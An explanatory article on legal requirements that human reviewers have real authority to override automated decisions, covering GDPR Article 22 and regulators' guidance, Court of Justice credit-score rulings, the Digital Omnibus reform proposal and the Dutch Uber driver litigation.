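# Legal requirements that human reviewers have real authority to override automated decisions

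## What it means to require a reviewer who can overrule the machine

Public bodies and companies use software to help decide who gets a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or medical treatment. Many laws allow this only if a human can overrule the software. These rules appear in European data protection law, the European Union's AI Act and American health insurance regulation. They differ on who the reviewer must be, when the review must happen and what the consequences are if the review was only a formality.

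Suppose a program compares a housing benefit claimant's declared income with tax records, finds a mismatch and marks the claim for refusal. A caseworker opens the file, sees the mark and signs the refusal. The signature turns the program's recommendation into a decision that changes what the claimant receives. If the program had sent the refusal letter by itself, the decision would have been solely automated, meaning made by technical means without meaningful human involvement. Whether the signature takes the decision out of that category depends on what else the caseworker could have done.

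A reviewer has formal authority if her job description lets her grant a claim against the machine's recommendation. She has practical authority if she can use that power on an ordinary working day, with the time, information and training she has, and without being penalized for it afterwards.

Many clerks in Poland's job centres had formal authority to overrule an automated system but deferred to it in practice. From 2014 to 2019 the system used 24 pieces of data about each unemployed person to assign them one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. The designers meant the profile as advice and left the final choice to the clerk. Yet many clerks treated the computer as the definitive decision-maker, the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas reported in HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for a Berlin internet research institute. Others treated the profile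 as one part of a wider assessment. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes the obstacles to overriding the system as heavy workloads, thin training and a lack of clear guidance on when to do so. In some offices local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A third of the unemployed were given the profile with the fewest options, so they could miss out on substantial help if a clerk did not use the power to override.

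### What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, lists detailed conditions in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, starting with the power to change the result. A prison officer who handles a parole file may see an algorithm's prediction of reoffending, but he can't change the prediction or the judge's ruling, so his presence adds nothing. The reviewer must also be able to use that power in time. If software turns a passenger away from a flight, a reviewer who reads the case the next morning is too late to change the result.

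The reviewer must also be competent, which means understanding both the subject and the limits of the system. For an automated diagnosis, that requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence, which the AEPD says includes facts the system never considered. In the benefit case, a caseworker who sees only the program's inputs can check its arithmetic but cannot discover that the claimant lost a job last week.

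Reviewers also need enough time. The AEPD calculates that a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in an eight-hour day has to read about 21 pages a minute. Even a skilled and independent reviewer could not check the reports properly at that pace.

The remaining condition is that disagreement carries no penalty. An organisation can breach it openly by capping overrides or punishing staff who make them, but making disagreement slightly more effort than agreement may also discourage overrides. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend immigration cases for decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on a year of freedom of information requests, reports that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. The Home Office gave the UK's information regulator,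 the ICO, a more reassuring account. It said that the tool only makes recommendations, that staff may accept or reject them, that user guides encourage staff to reject unsuitable actions, and that there are no targets for acceptance or rejection. Both accounts can be true. The lack of targets removes one pressure, but an official with a backlog still saves time by agreeing. Neither account establishes how often officials agree when they should not.

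Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the scheme had targets, and according to the EDPS many staff processed notices without proper review because management put volume ahead of accuracy.

Some researchers think effective oversight depends on more than working conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person must want to do the job properly. A statute can hardly require this, but it can forbid the targets and penalties that lead reviewers to stop caring, which is perhaps why regulators' lists focus more on the employer than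 on the reviewer's state of mind.

### Nominal review, and why counting overrides does not settle it

When any of these conditions is missing, the review is likely to be nominal, with a person approving the system's output but having no real influence on the result. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warned in September 2026 that a human presence does not by itself amount to meaningful involvement. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, took up the warning in *Human rights in the loop* (2026). He argues that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and technology, and that an override button gives little assurance if staff poorly understand it or cannot reach it in time.

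Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny, is one common cause of nominal review. Experimenters have found it even among experienced radiologists. The EDPS reasons that if a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. But review can also be nominal without bias. A Polish clerk whose manager had banned overrides might have seen that a profile was wrong, but her review was still nominal, and training her to distrust computers would not have changed that.

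The obvious way to check whether human review is working is to measure the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that reviewers reject or change. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, proposes override frequency as one indicator. But the rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system errs. Suppose a program recommends refusing 1,000 benefit claims and caseworkers override 20 of those recommendations, a rate of 2 per cent. If exactly those 20 were wrong, the review worked perfectly. If 150 were wrong, the rate is still 2 per cent, but at least 130 people lost a benefit they were owed.

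A high override rate does not prove that the review is good. Niklas found that some Polish clerks adjusted a profile to suit what the unemployed person expected, which changes the outcome without necessarily improving the judgement behind it. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly should not be in use.

The checklist does contain better tests. An organisation can plant known errors among the real cases, where this harms nobody, and record how many its reviewers catch and how quickly. It can also have reviewers occasionally decide cases without the software's help, and compare those decisions with the ones they make after seeing a recommendation. This would give some idea of how much the recommendations influence them. Both tests require the organisation's cooperation, and an organisation that suspects its reviews are nominal has little reason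 to volunteer.

### Three ways to write the requirement

Legislators have built the human reviewer into law in three main ways, and the choice affects what somebody later has to prove.

A law can forbid or limit solely automated decisions but exempt those with meaningful human involvement before the decision is made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, follows this design. Where the GDPR permits full automation by exception, the individual can usually ask for human intervention, meaning review by a person after the decision. Levitina, in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (2024), distinguishes these two stages and notes that in both the individual must accept whatever reviewer the organisation supplies, with no say over the quality.

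This design gives the organisation a motive to put a person into the process, and the cheapest person to add is one who signs everything. An organisation that counts its caseworker's signature as meaningful involvement will also conclude that the rules on automated decisions do not apply to it. As Levitina points out, it may then choose not to tell people about the software, so the claimants with most reason to complain of a nominal review may never learn that software was involved in their cases.

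A different approach is to impose a duty of oversight on those who make and use the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, does this for high-risk AI systems, meaning those in listed uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, or in certain regulated products. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build in the means of oversight. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. Having a human involved does not exempt anyone from these duties. An inspector could in principle check the interface, staffing and training records and find a breach before it harmed anyone. The weakness is that a reviewer may still agree with the system every time, even with good equipment and staffing.

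The law can also reserve the decision to a qualified professional. California did this for health insurers in 2024, allowing only a physician or similarly qualified clinician to decide that care is not medically necessary. A professional licence is strong evidence of competence, and the statute itself gives the reviewer formal authority. But the requirement does not ensure that the reviewer has enough time or independence, since a doctor can sign denials about as fast as a clerk can. In a dispute, it is much harder to establish what the doctor did before signing than who signed.

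### Who can act on a nominal review

Four forms of enforcement come up repeatedly. One is an audit, in which a regulator examines many cases together. This makes nominal review easiest to detect, because the regulator can see that approvals take a few seconds each or that a reviewer has not disagreed in a year. Audits depend on records, so the EDPS, in its checklist, asks institutions to log every override and to sample their decision logs, giving 10 per cent as an example. A regulator may then fine the organisation, but a fine does not necessarily reopen any of the decisions.

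In an individual appeal, the claimant gets a fresh review of her case, and perhaps her money, without anyone having to ask whether the first caseworker read the file. A private lawsuit can reveal more about the original review, because a court may order the organisation to hand over internal records of how its reviewers worked. But the claimant needs a law that lets her sue and enough initial evidence to avoid dismissal before she gets those records.

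Campaigners at the Panoptykon Foundation persuaded Poland's Human Rights Commissioner to challenge the country's profiling system in the Constitutional Court, which held in 2018 that the legislation behind it violated the constitution. The government dropped the system a year later, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Because the ruling concerned the law that set up the system, nobody had to prove that a particular clerk had failed to review a particular file.

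### From the French law of 1978 to the 1995 directive

France enacted this requirement in January 1978, in a data protection law whose final wording appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). Under Article 2, court decisions that involved an assessment of human conduct could not be based, even in part, on automated processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could draw on such processing, as long as it was not their sole basis.

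Article 3 added a right to know and contest the data and reasoning behind automated results. The law also created a national commission that could inspect systems on site, receive complaints, issue warnings and report offences to prosecutors. In disputes over whether stored data were correct, Article 36 generally put the burden of proof on the body that held them. Article 2 had no similar burden-of-proof rule for whether a human had really made a judgement.

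Portugal and Spain introduced similar provisions in the early 1990s, and in 1995 the EU included one in its Data Protection Directive. The French government later told the Assemblée nationale that France had done much to inspire the directive. Article 15 adopted the French rule for officials and companies, including the "sole" basis condition. It gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or significant effects based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like their work performance, creditworthiness or conduct.

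*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) recounts the drafting history, which shows two distinct concerns. In 1990 the European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions about themselves, which they cannot do when an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. By 1992 it was also concerned that human decision-makers might give too much weight to computer output, which it said has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their responsibility. This problem is now called automation bias. The Commission's example was an employer who rejects a job applicant solely on the results of a computerised psychological test.

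Bygrave also recognized that "solely", read strictly, would leave the article with no decisions to cover, because people write the programs and so no decision is wholly automatic. He proposed that the word cover any decision formally attributed to a person if it originates in automated processing and nobody actively assesses the result before it becomes final. This would include a decision that a caseworker signs without looking at it.

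Reading Article 15 this way did not make it effective. The right applied only if there was a decision, it had legal or significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the data processed were meant to evaluate personal aspects of the individual. Bygrave called this structure a "house of cards" because the right fell away if any one condition failed. National legislators could choose between a ban, as in Belgium, and a right that individuals had to invoke, as in Norway, which is outside the EU but adopted the same rule. Even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to look critically at its criteria, not to change them. Researchers in FIDIS, a European network on identity and privacy, looked for court cases on the article and found none. The lack of cases is weak evidence of compliance, because organisations could easily escape the article and claimants had little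 to gain by relying on it.

In May 2018 the GDPR replaced the directive and kept the rule as Article 22. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since required more of reviewers, in more detail, and given more people the power to check their work. The caseworker's signature looks the same whether she weighed the claim or only saw the mark, so the test for each law is still whether she weighed the claim and whether anyone outside her office can find out.

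## GDPR Article 22 and the European guidance on meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both companies and public bodies. It does not use the word "meaningful", but regulators developed the requirement of meaningful human involvement in guidance. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has since decided two cases about credit scores that affect when a human reviewer makes a legal difference. The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU but has now replaced its version of Article 22.

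### The four paragraphs

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as income or reliability. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. An automated refusal of housing benefit also qualifies, since it denies the claimant a legal entitlement.

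Article 22 kept the 1995 directive's word "right", so some lawyers thought it applied only when a person invoked it. The regulators treated it as a ban, and in December 2023 the Court of Justice agreed. It called paragraph 1 a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody has objected. This helps people who don't object because they don't know that software refused them.

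Paragraph 2 lifts the ban if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An online lender would probably rely on the contract exception, and a tax office on a statute.

Paragraph 3 requires a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) that relies on a contract or on consent to let the person at least obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The paragraph does not cover decisions that a law authorises, because that law must contain its own safeguards. The Court of Justice has held that those safeguards must include at least the same three rights.

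Under paragraph 4, a solely automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In both cases, the controller must have suitable safeguards in place.

The bank's obligations to an applicant therefore depend on when a human reviews the application. If a loan officer meaningfully considers it before the bank refuses it, the bank needs no exception and the applicant has none of the rights in paragraph 3. If the software refuses the application by itself, the bank must fit within an exception, and a human reviews the case only if the applicant asks.

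Human involvement before a decision is expensive because it has to happen in every case, whereas intervention afterwards happens only when somebody complains. A bank that refuses 10,000 applicants and receives complaints from 1 per cent of them has 100 files to reopen. The later reviewer also has the advantage of knowing that someone disputes the result, and the applicant can give her evidence that the software never had, such as a new employment contract.

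### The guidelines of 2018

The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities set up under the directive that the GDPR replaced, adopted guidelines on Article 22 in October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018. Lawyers usually call them by their document number, WP251. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in May 2018 and endorsed the guidelines at its first meeting.

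In the central passage, which the AEPD reproduces in its own guidance, the Working Party wrote that a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count as human involvement, the oversight must come from a person who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

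In the housing benefit case, the caseworker has authority if she is allowed to grant a claim the program marked for refusal. She is competent if she knows the benefit rules and the program's limits well enough to notice a mistake. She considers all the relevant data if she reads the claimant's letters as well as the income figures the program compared.

A reviewer's actual influence on the result is harder to define. A caseworker who studies a file and agrees with a correct recommendation has done her job, so influence can't require her to change results. An example from the Working Party suggests a better reading. Software produces what is in effect a recommendation, and the decision is not solely automated if a human reviews it and "takes account of other factors" in making the final decision. On this reading, the caseworker has influence if something in the file could have led her to decide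 differently. But that depends on what she would have done in other circumstances, and her signature is poor evidence of it.

Other cases are easy to assess. In an example the AEPD takes from the ICO, a factory monitors its workers' productivity and the system uses the figures to set their pay for each shift, without any human review.

The guidelines set much the same standard for a reviewer who intervenes after the decision. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change it, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person has added. A bank therefore can't satisfy Article 22(3) by having an employee rerun the software and report the same result.

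Controllers must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks, before they start high-risk processing. In its guidelines, the Working Party also asked them to record in the assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The GDPR requires an assessment for extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions, and the Working Party read this to include decisions that are not fully automated. A bank that considers itself outside Article 22 because loan officers take part in its decisions may therefore still have to describe what they do. It doesn't have to publish the description, but a regulator can demand it.

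WP251 is not binding law. A regulator can fine a bank for breaching Article 22 but not for breaching the guidelines, and a court may interpret the Article differently. The guidelines carry weight mainly because the authorities that wrote them also investigate complaints. The GDPR's accountability rule requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, so an organisation under investigation must produce evidence that its human reviews were real.

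People who suspect a breach can complain to the regulator or go to court, as drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber did. Fines for breaching Article 22 can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### How Spain and the Netherlands made the test checkable

The AEPD divides the Working Party's test into authority, training, independence and means. Besides limits on time and information, it warns that an organisation that has invested in an automated system may discourage staff from questioning it. The reviewer's supervisors may also defer to the system, so the AEPD calls for continuous review of the decision process, in some cases with more than one person supervising. Reviewers also need software that can analyse data in the system's format or convert it to one they can read.

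An inspector could check for evidence of many of these factors. Job descriptions show who may change an outcome, and the case-handling software shows whether a caseworker can enter a different result. Staff rosters and caseloads give the average time available for each file. This evidence can sometimes prove that a caseworker had no chance to think about a particular claim, but it can't prove that she did think about it.

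The Dutch data protection authority (AP) wrote *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, for the people inside organisations who set up a review ("designers") and those who carry it out ("assessors"). It deals mainly with review before the decision, although it uses "intervention" for review both before and after. The AP acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes a review meaningful, and it cites two legal scholars who found little help in the few court rulings. It based the document on the guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions and its own staff's experience.

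The AP is strictest about the information assessors can consider. If they are not free to judge whether facts beyond the algorithm's data are relevant, it reasons, their assessment may mean so little that the decision still counts as solely automated. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, but a person would quickly recognise the typing error. An algorithm may treat an empty address field as suspicious when the person has a protected address. In another of the AP's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the assessor sees that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

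The AP derives questions for designers from such cases, including whether assessors can get information that the algorithm lacks, whether they can disregard or correct its data, and on what basis they may go against the algorithm. A benefits office could answer these by trying to correct a wrong income figure in its case-handling system. If the caseworker can only accept the figure or send the file to another department, her authority to correct the data is limited in practice.

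Even a reviewer with full information can find it hard to trust her own judgement. The AP describes an interviewer who thinks a job candidate lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The interviewer may start to doubt herself because she can't express her impression as precisely as the score. Requiring detailed reasons for every override may make this worse, because the reviewer then has to justify her impression over the score.

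The AP also considers an intermediary that assesses claims for insurers and instructs both the algorithm's designers and the human assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The algorithm and the assessors would then lean the same way, so comparing their decisions would reveal little, and an inspector would have to find the instruction itself.

The document also acknowledges that assessors have biases of their own and may struggle to weigh many factors at once. Asking people for more information can burden them, and data protection law limits what assessors may collect. The AP adds that a meaningful review does not make an unethical decision acceptable. It expects organisations to find good review fairly easy for algorithms that follow fixed rules, and harder for machine learning systems, where the link between input and output is difficult to explain.

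The AP took comments until 6 April 2025 and planned to publish a revised version later that year. It warned readers not to treat the document as a checklist, since not every question suits every process. This is sensible advice for designers, but it limits the document's use against them, because an organisation with bad answers to several questions may not have broken the law, even if those answers give a regulator reason to investigate.

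### When a credit score is already the decision

The Spanish and Dutch guidance focuses on the person who makes the final decision. In a case involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice considered the company that supplies the score.

SCHUFA scores how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and provides the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders chose whom to lend to.

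The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred Case C-634/21 to the Court of Justice, saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender might have to, but it would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. An agency that produces a score automatically makes an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. In the German text, the language of the case, the test is whether the contract depends on the score *maßgeblich*, or decisively. The AEPD's summary likewise describes a third party relying on the score "in a decisive way".

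The Court set no percentage, but relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse almost all consumer loan applicants with insufficient scores. It also left that court to decide whether a German statute on scoring authorised SCHUFA's practice under the exceptions in paragraph 2.

Suppose a bank clerk receives loan applications from 200 people with low scores from a credit agency and refuses 196 of them. She has formal authority to depart from the score, since she granted the other four loans. But she refused 98 per cent of these applicants, much like the pattern in the Wiesbaden case. If the low scores explain those refusals, the agency made automated decisions about the applicants and needs an exception under Article 22(2).

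Whether the bank has also made solely automated decisions depends on what the clerk did. If she looked only at the score, her involvement was not meaningful and the bank needs an exception too. If she read each applicant's payslips and considered lending despite the score, the bank has a good argument that its decisions fall outside Article 22. The agency may still fall under Article 22, because the Court's test for the agency is how heavily the bank relied on the score.

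The 98 per cent could also be misleading. Suppose 180 of the low scorers had recently lost their jobs, and the clerk would have refused them without any score. The remaining 20 are better evidence of how much she relied on the score, and she refused 16 of them. A national court would have to decide whether that is strong enough, and it would need the bank's files to establish these facts.

Another bank might buy the same scores but lend to 90 of its 200 low scorers after looking at their savings. The agency did the same calculation for both banks, yet it probably made automated decisions only about the first bank's applicants. Its legal duties therefore depend on how its customers use the scores, which it may not be able to see and has some reason not to ask about.

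After the ruling, a credit agency can no longer avoid Article 22 just because a clerk at the bank is involved, if the clerk nearly always follows the agency's score. The same reasoning could apply to other suppliers, such as a company that ranks job applicants for employers, but the Court ruled only on credit scores.

### What an organisation must explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice decided how much people can learn about an automated credit score, in the Austrian case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, and CK wanted to know what that included.

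The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell CK that it would have found her creditworthy if she had lived at her address for another two years.

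An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interests against the individual's. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally put business secrets ahead of the right of access.

The judges connected this explanation to the rights in paragraph 3. A person can hardly contest a decision, or say anything useful to the human who reviews it, without knowing what produced it. If CK learns that the agency counted a debt she had already paid, she can ask the reviewer to check that debt.

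But an organisation owes this explanation only if the decision was solely automated. Suppose a bank scores applicants with its own software and says that a clerk reviewed every refusal. An applicant who suspects that the clerk only signed may have to show that the review was nominal before she is entitled to learn how the score was used, though she wanted that information to help her prove it. The SCHUFA ruling helps her only if an outside agency supplied the score, because she can then ask the agency instead.

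### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in its data omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. It proposed replacing the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions. It also proposed letting a controller rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording.

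The Court of Justice already treats paragraph 1 as a ban with exceptions, so the new opening might have changed little in practice. The change to the contract exception mattered more. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary for a contract if an effective and less intrusive method exists, so a bank that could hire enough loan officers might struggle to justify fully automating its loan decisions. The Commission's wording, as the law firm Philip Lee summarised it, would permit solely automated decisions for contracts "even if a human alternative exists".

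The Commission said it wanted greater legal certainty, and there is a real problem behind this. A person could in principle make almost any decision about a contract, so a very strict reading of "necessary" would leave the exception with nothing to cover. The Working Party did not read it that strictly, and accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the Commission's assurance that the package was not intended to weaken protections.

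EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, disagreed. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* describes the proposal as weakening one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. If a bank took full advantage of the change, a human would no longer consider every application before a refusal, and would review only the cases of people who complained. Those least able to complain would get no human review.

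Even someone worried about nominal review has a reason to support the change. A bank that now employs clerks to sign refusals, and claims on that basis that Article 22 does not apply, could admit that its decisions are automated. It would then have to tell applicants so, explain the logic and provide human intervention on request. Some applicants would be better off than with a clerk who never reads the file. But the change would not oblige the bank to admit this, and a bank whose clerks do read the files could dismiss those clerks too.

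The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, at first appeared to drop the changes to Article 22 in its draft of February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), which welcomed this. Industry groups objected to the Council diluting the package as a whole. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement*, signed by associations of technology companies and others, blames overlapping and contradictory digital rules for unnecessary costs and less innovation.

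By 21 May, the Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (2026) included a reworked Article 22. It restores the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and repeats the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Recital 38 in the preamble keeps the Commission's idea about contracts by allowing a controller to automate a decision that a human could also make. Under the same recital, controllers should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but need not compare them with a human decision-maker.

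*EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, criticizes the Council for moving much of the Commission's reform into recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but they are not binding in the way its articles are. The difference may matter less for Article 22, because it uses the word "necessary" and judges read recitals to interpret such vague terms.

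The Council was due to agree its position in June, but Germany and seven other governments asked for more time, AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports. It reached agreement on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the agreed positions on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows what the governments were considering five months earlier, and the wording they take into negotiations may differ.

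Parliament seems more protective of the existing rules. In June its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament itself still had no position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and negotiations with the Council cannot begin until it has one. The heads of government had asked for a deal on all the pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026. Until a deal is reached, the 2018 wording of Article 22 remains in force, and a bank that relies on the contract exception must still show that automation is necessary.

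## How Article 22 was enforced against Uber

Uber uses software to detect possible fraud by drivers, and drivers who lose access to its app can no longer earn money through it. Two Dutch proceedings have tested this practice against Article 22. In one, four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam for permanently closing their accounts. Uber replied that its employees had reviewed each case, so the court had to decide whether those reviews were genuine. In the other, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for blocking drivers with no human review beforehand, so that question did not arise.

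### How the drivers lost in 2021

Uber messaged each of the four drivers that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions and that Uber had given them no chance to respond.

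Uber said people had made the decisions. Its software detected possible fraud, and a specialised team investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. The team could deactivate an account only if two of its employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention", as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports, and rejected the drivers' claim.

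Under the two-employee rule, either employee could save a driver's account by disagreeing, so both had formal authority to overrule the software. That looks like a strong safeguard, but the rule alone is not evidence that anyone on the team ever disagreed.

*The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that in Dutch civil cases, a judge treats one party's statement as proven if the other party does not contest it. The drivers claimed that the decisions were automated but did not contest Uber's description of its team's work, so the court accepted that description without looking into it. The court therefore found no solely automated decision, and the drivers also lost their claim to an explanation of the software.

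The drivers could hardly have contested the description in detail, because they knew what messages they had received but not who had opened their files or for how long. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the drivers, and Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain their data, criticised the court's rulings that month. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that they objected that drivers had to prove they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency.

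Gellert and colleagues, who are legal academics, considered the case "clear-cut" because a whole team had made the decisions. They knew that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement, but saw no sign of it in the procedure, which neither side disputed.

A few weeks before this ruling, the same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers in a default judgment, because Uber had not appeared. Uber said it had not known about the case, but the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, according to ITV's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021). The judgment is poor evidence of how courts assess human review, since Uber presented no evidence of such review.

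### What the court of appeal found missing

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber again relied on its reviewers, who worked in a risk team in Kraków. It said its protocols required them to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. Such a review would largely meet the test in the 2018 guidelines.

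The court was not persuaded that meaningful human intervention had taken place, because Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (as translated in WageIndicator's *April 2023*). Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop".

Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. It also had no examples of the team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and then deciding whether to make it permanent, and no figures on such cases.

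Such figures might have helped Uber. If the software had flagged 1,000 drivers and the team had cleared 200 of them after checking their trips and speaking to them, the court would have known that a flag did not decide the outcome by itself. To show that somebody had considered these three drivers' files, Uber would still have needed the reviewers' notes or some record of contact with the drivers.

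Uber's privacy notice from the period was also hard to reconcile with its defence. BDK Advokati reports that the notice listed the deactivation of users found to have committed fraud as an example of automated decision-making.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account. Nobody disputed this, and the court thought it made real human involvement plausible enough. An interview can give a reviewer facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But a company can also hold an interview after it has already decided, so the interview alone does not show that a good answer would have prevented the deactivation.

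### Who had to prove that the review was real

Under the general rule for Dutch civil cases, a party that relies on a fact must prove it, unless a special rule or fairness requires otherwise. A driver who invokes Article 22 would then have to prove that nobody had meaningfully reviewed his case. The GDPR's accountability rule, however, requires the controller to be able to demonstrate its compliance.

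In the course slides *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, Dutch law professor Zwenne (2023) compares the two rules and cites a case against Facebook. In that case, the Amsterdam District Court held on 15 March 2023 that the GDPR departs from the general rule, and that Facebook's Irish company therefore had to prove it had processed data lawfully and properly informed its users. The court noted that the relevant facts lay mainly within Facebook's domain.

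Similarly, Uber could find out in an afternoon how often its risk team in Kraków had cleared a driver, while the driver could not find out without Uber's help. But the Facebook case was about a duty to inform users, and a district court's ruling does not bind a court of appeal. The argument also has a gap, because the accountability rule requires a controller to show that it obeyed the GDPR's principles, whereas Uber was arguing that Article 22's ban did not cover its decisions.

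The court of appeal decided the drivers' case less than three weeks later. In BDK Advokati's account, the drivers won because Uber's explanation was insufficient, not because they had proved anything about what happened in Kraków. Uber at least had to support its description with specifics, whoever formally bore the burden of proof. This matters greatly to people in the drivers' position, who can usually say only that they received a message and nobody spoke to them.

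### What the drivers won

Uber had to give the three successful drivers the personal data behind their deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. It also had to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", as Metikoš (2023) reports in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments.

Uber argued that giving the drivers this information would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters avoid detection. The court answered that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary, because Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its secrets.

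The driver who had attended an interview did not get this explanation, because the court limited it to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Under that approach, a person would not have to show that a human review was nominal before getting an explanation.

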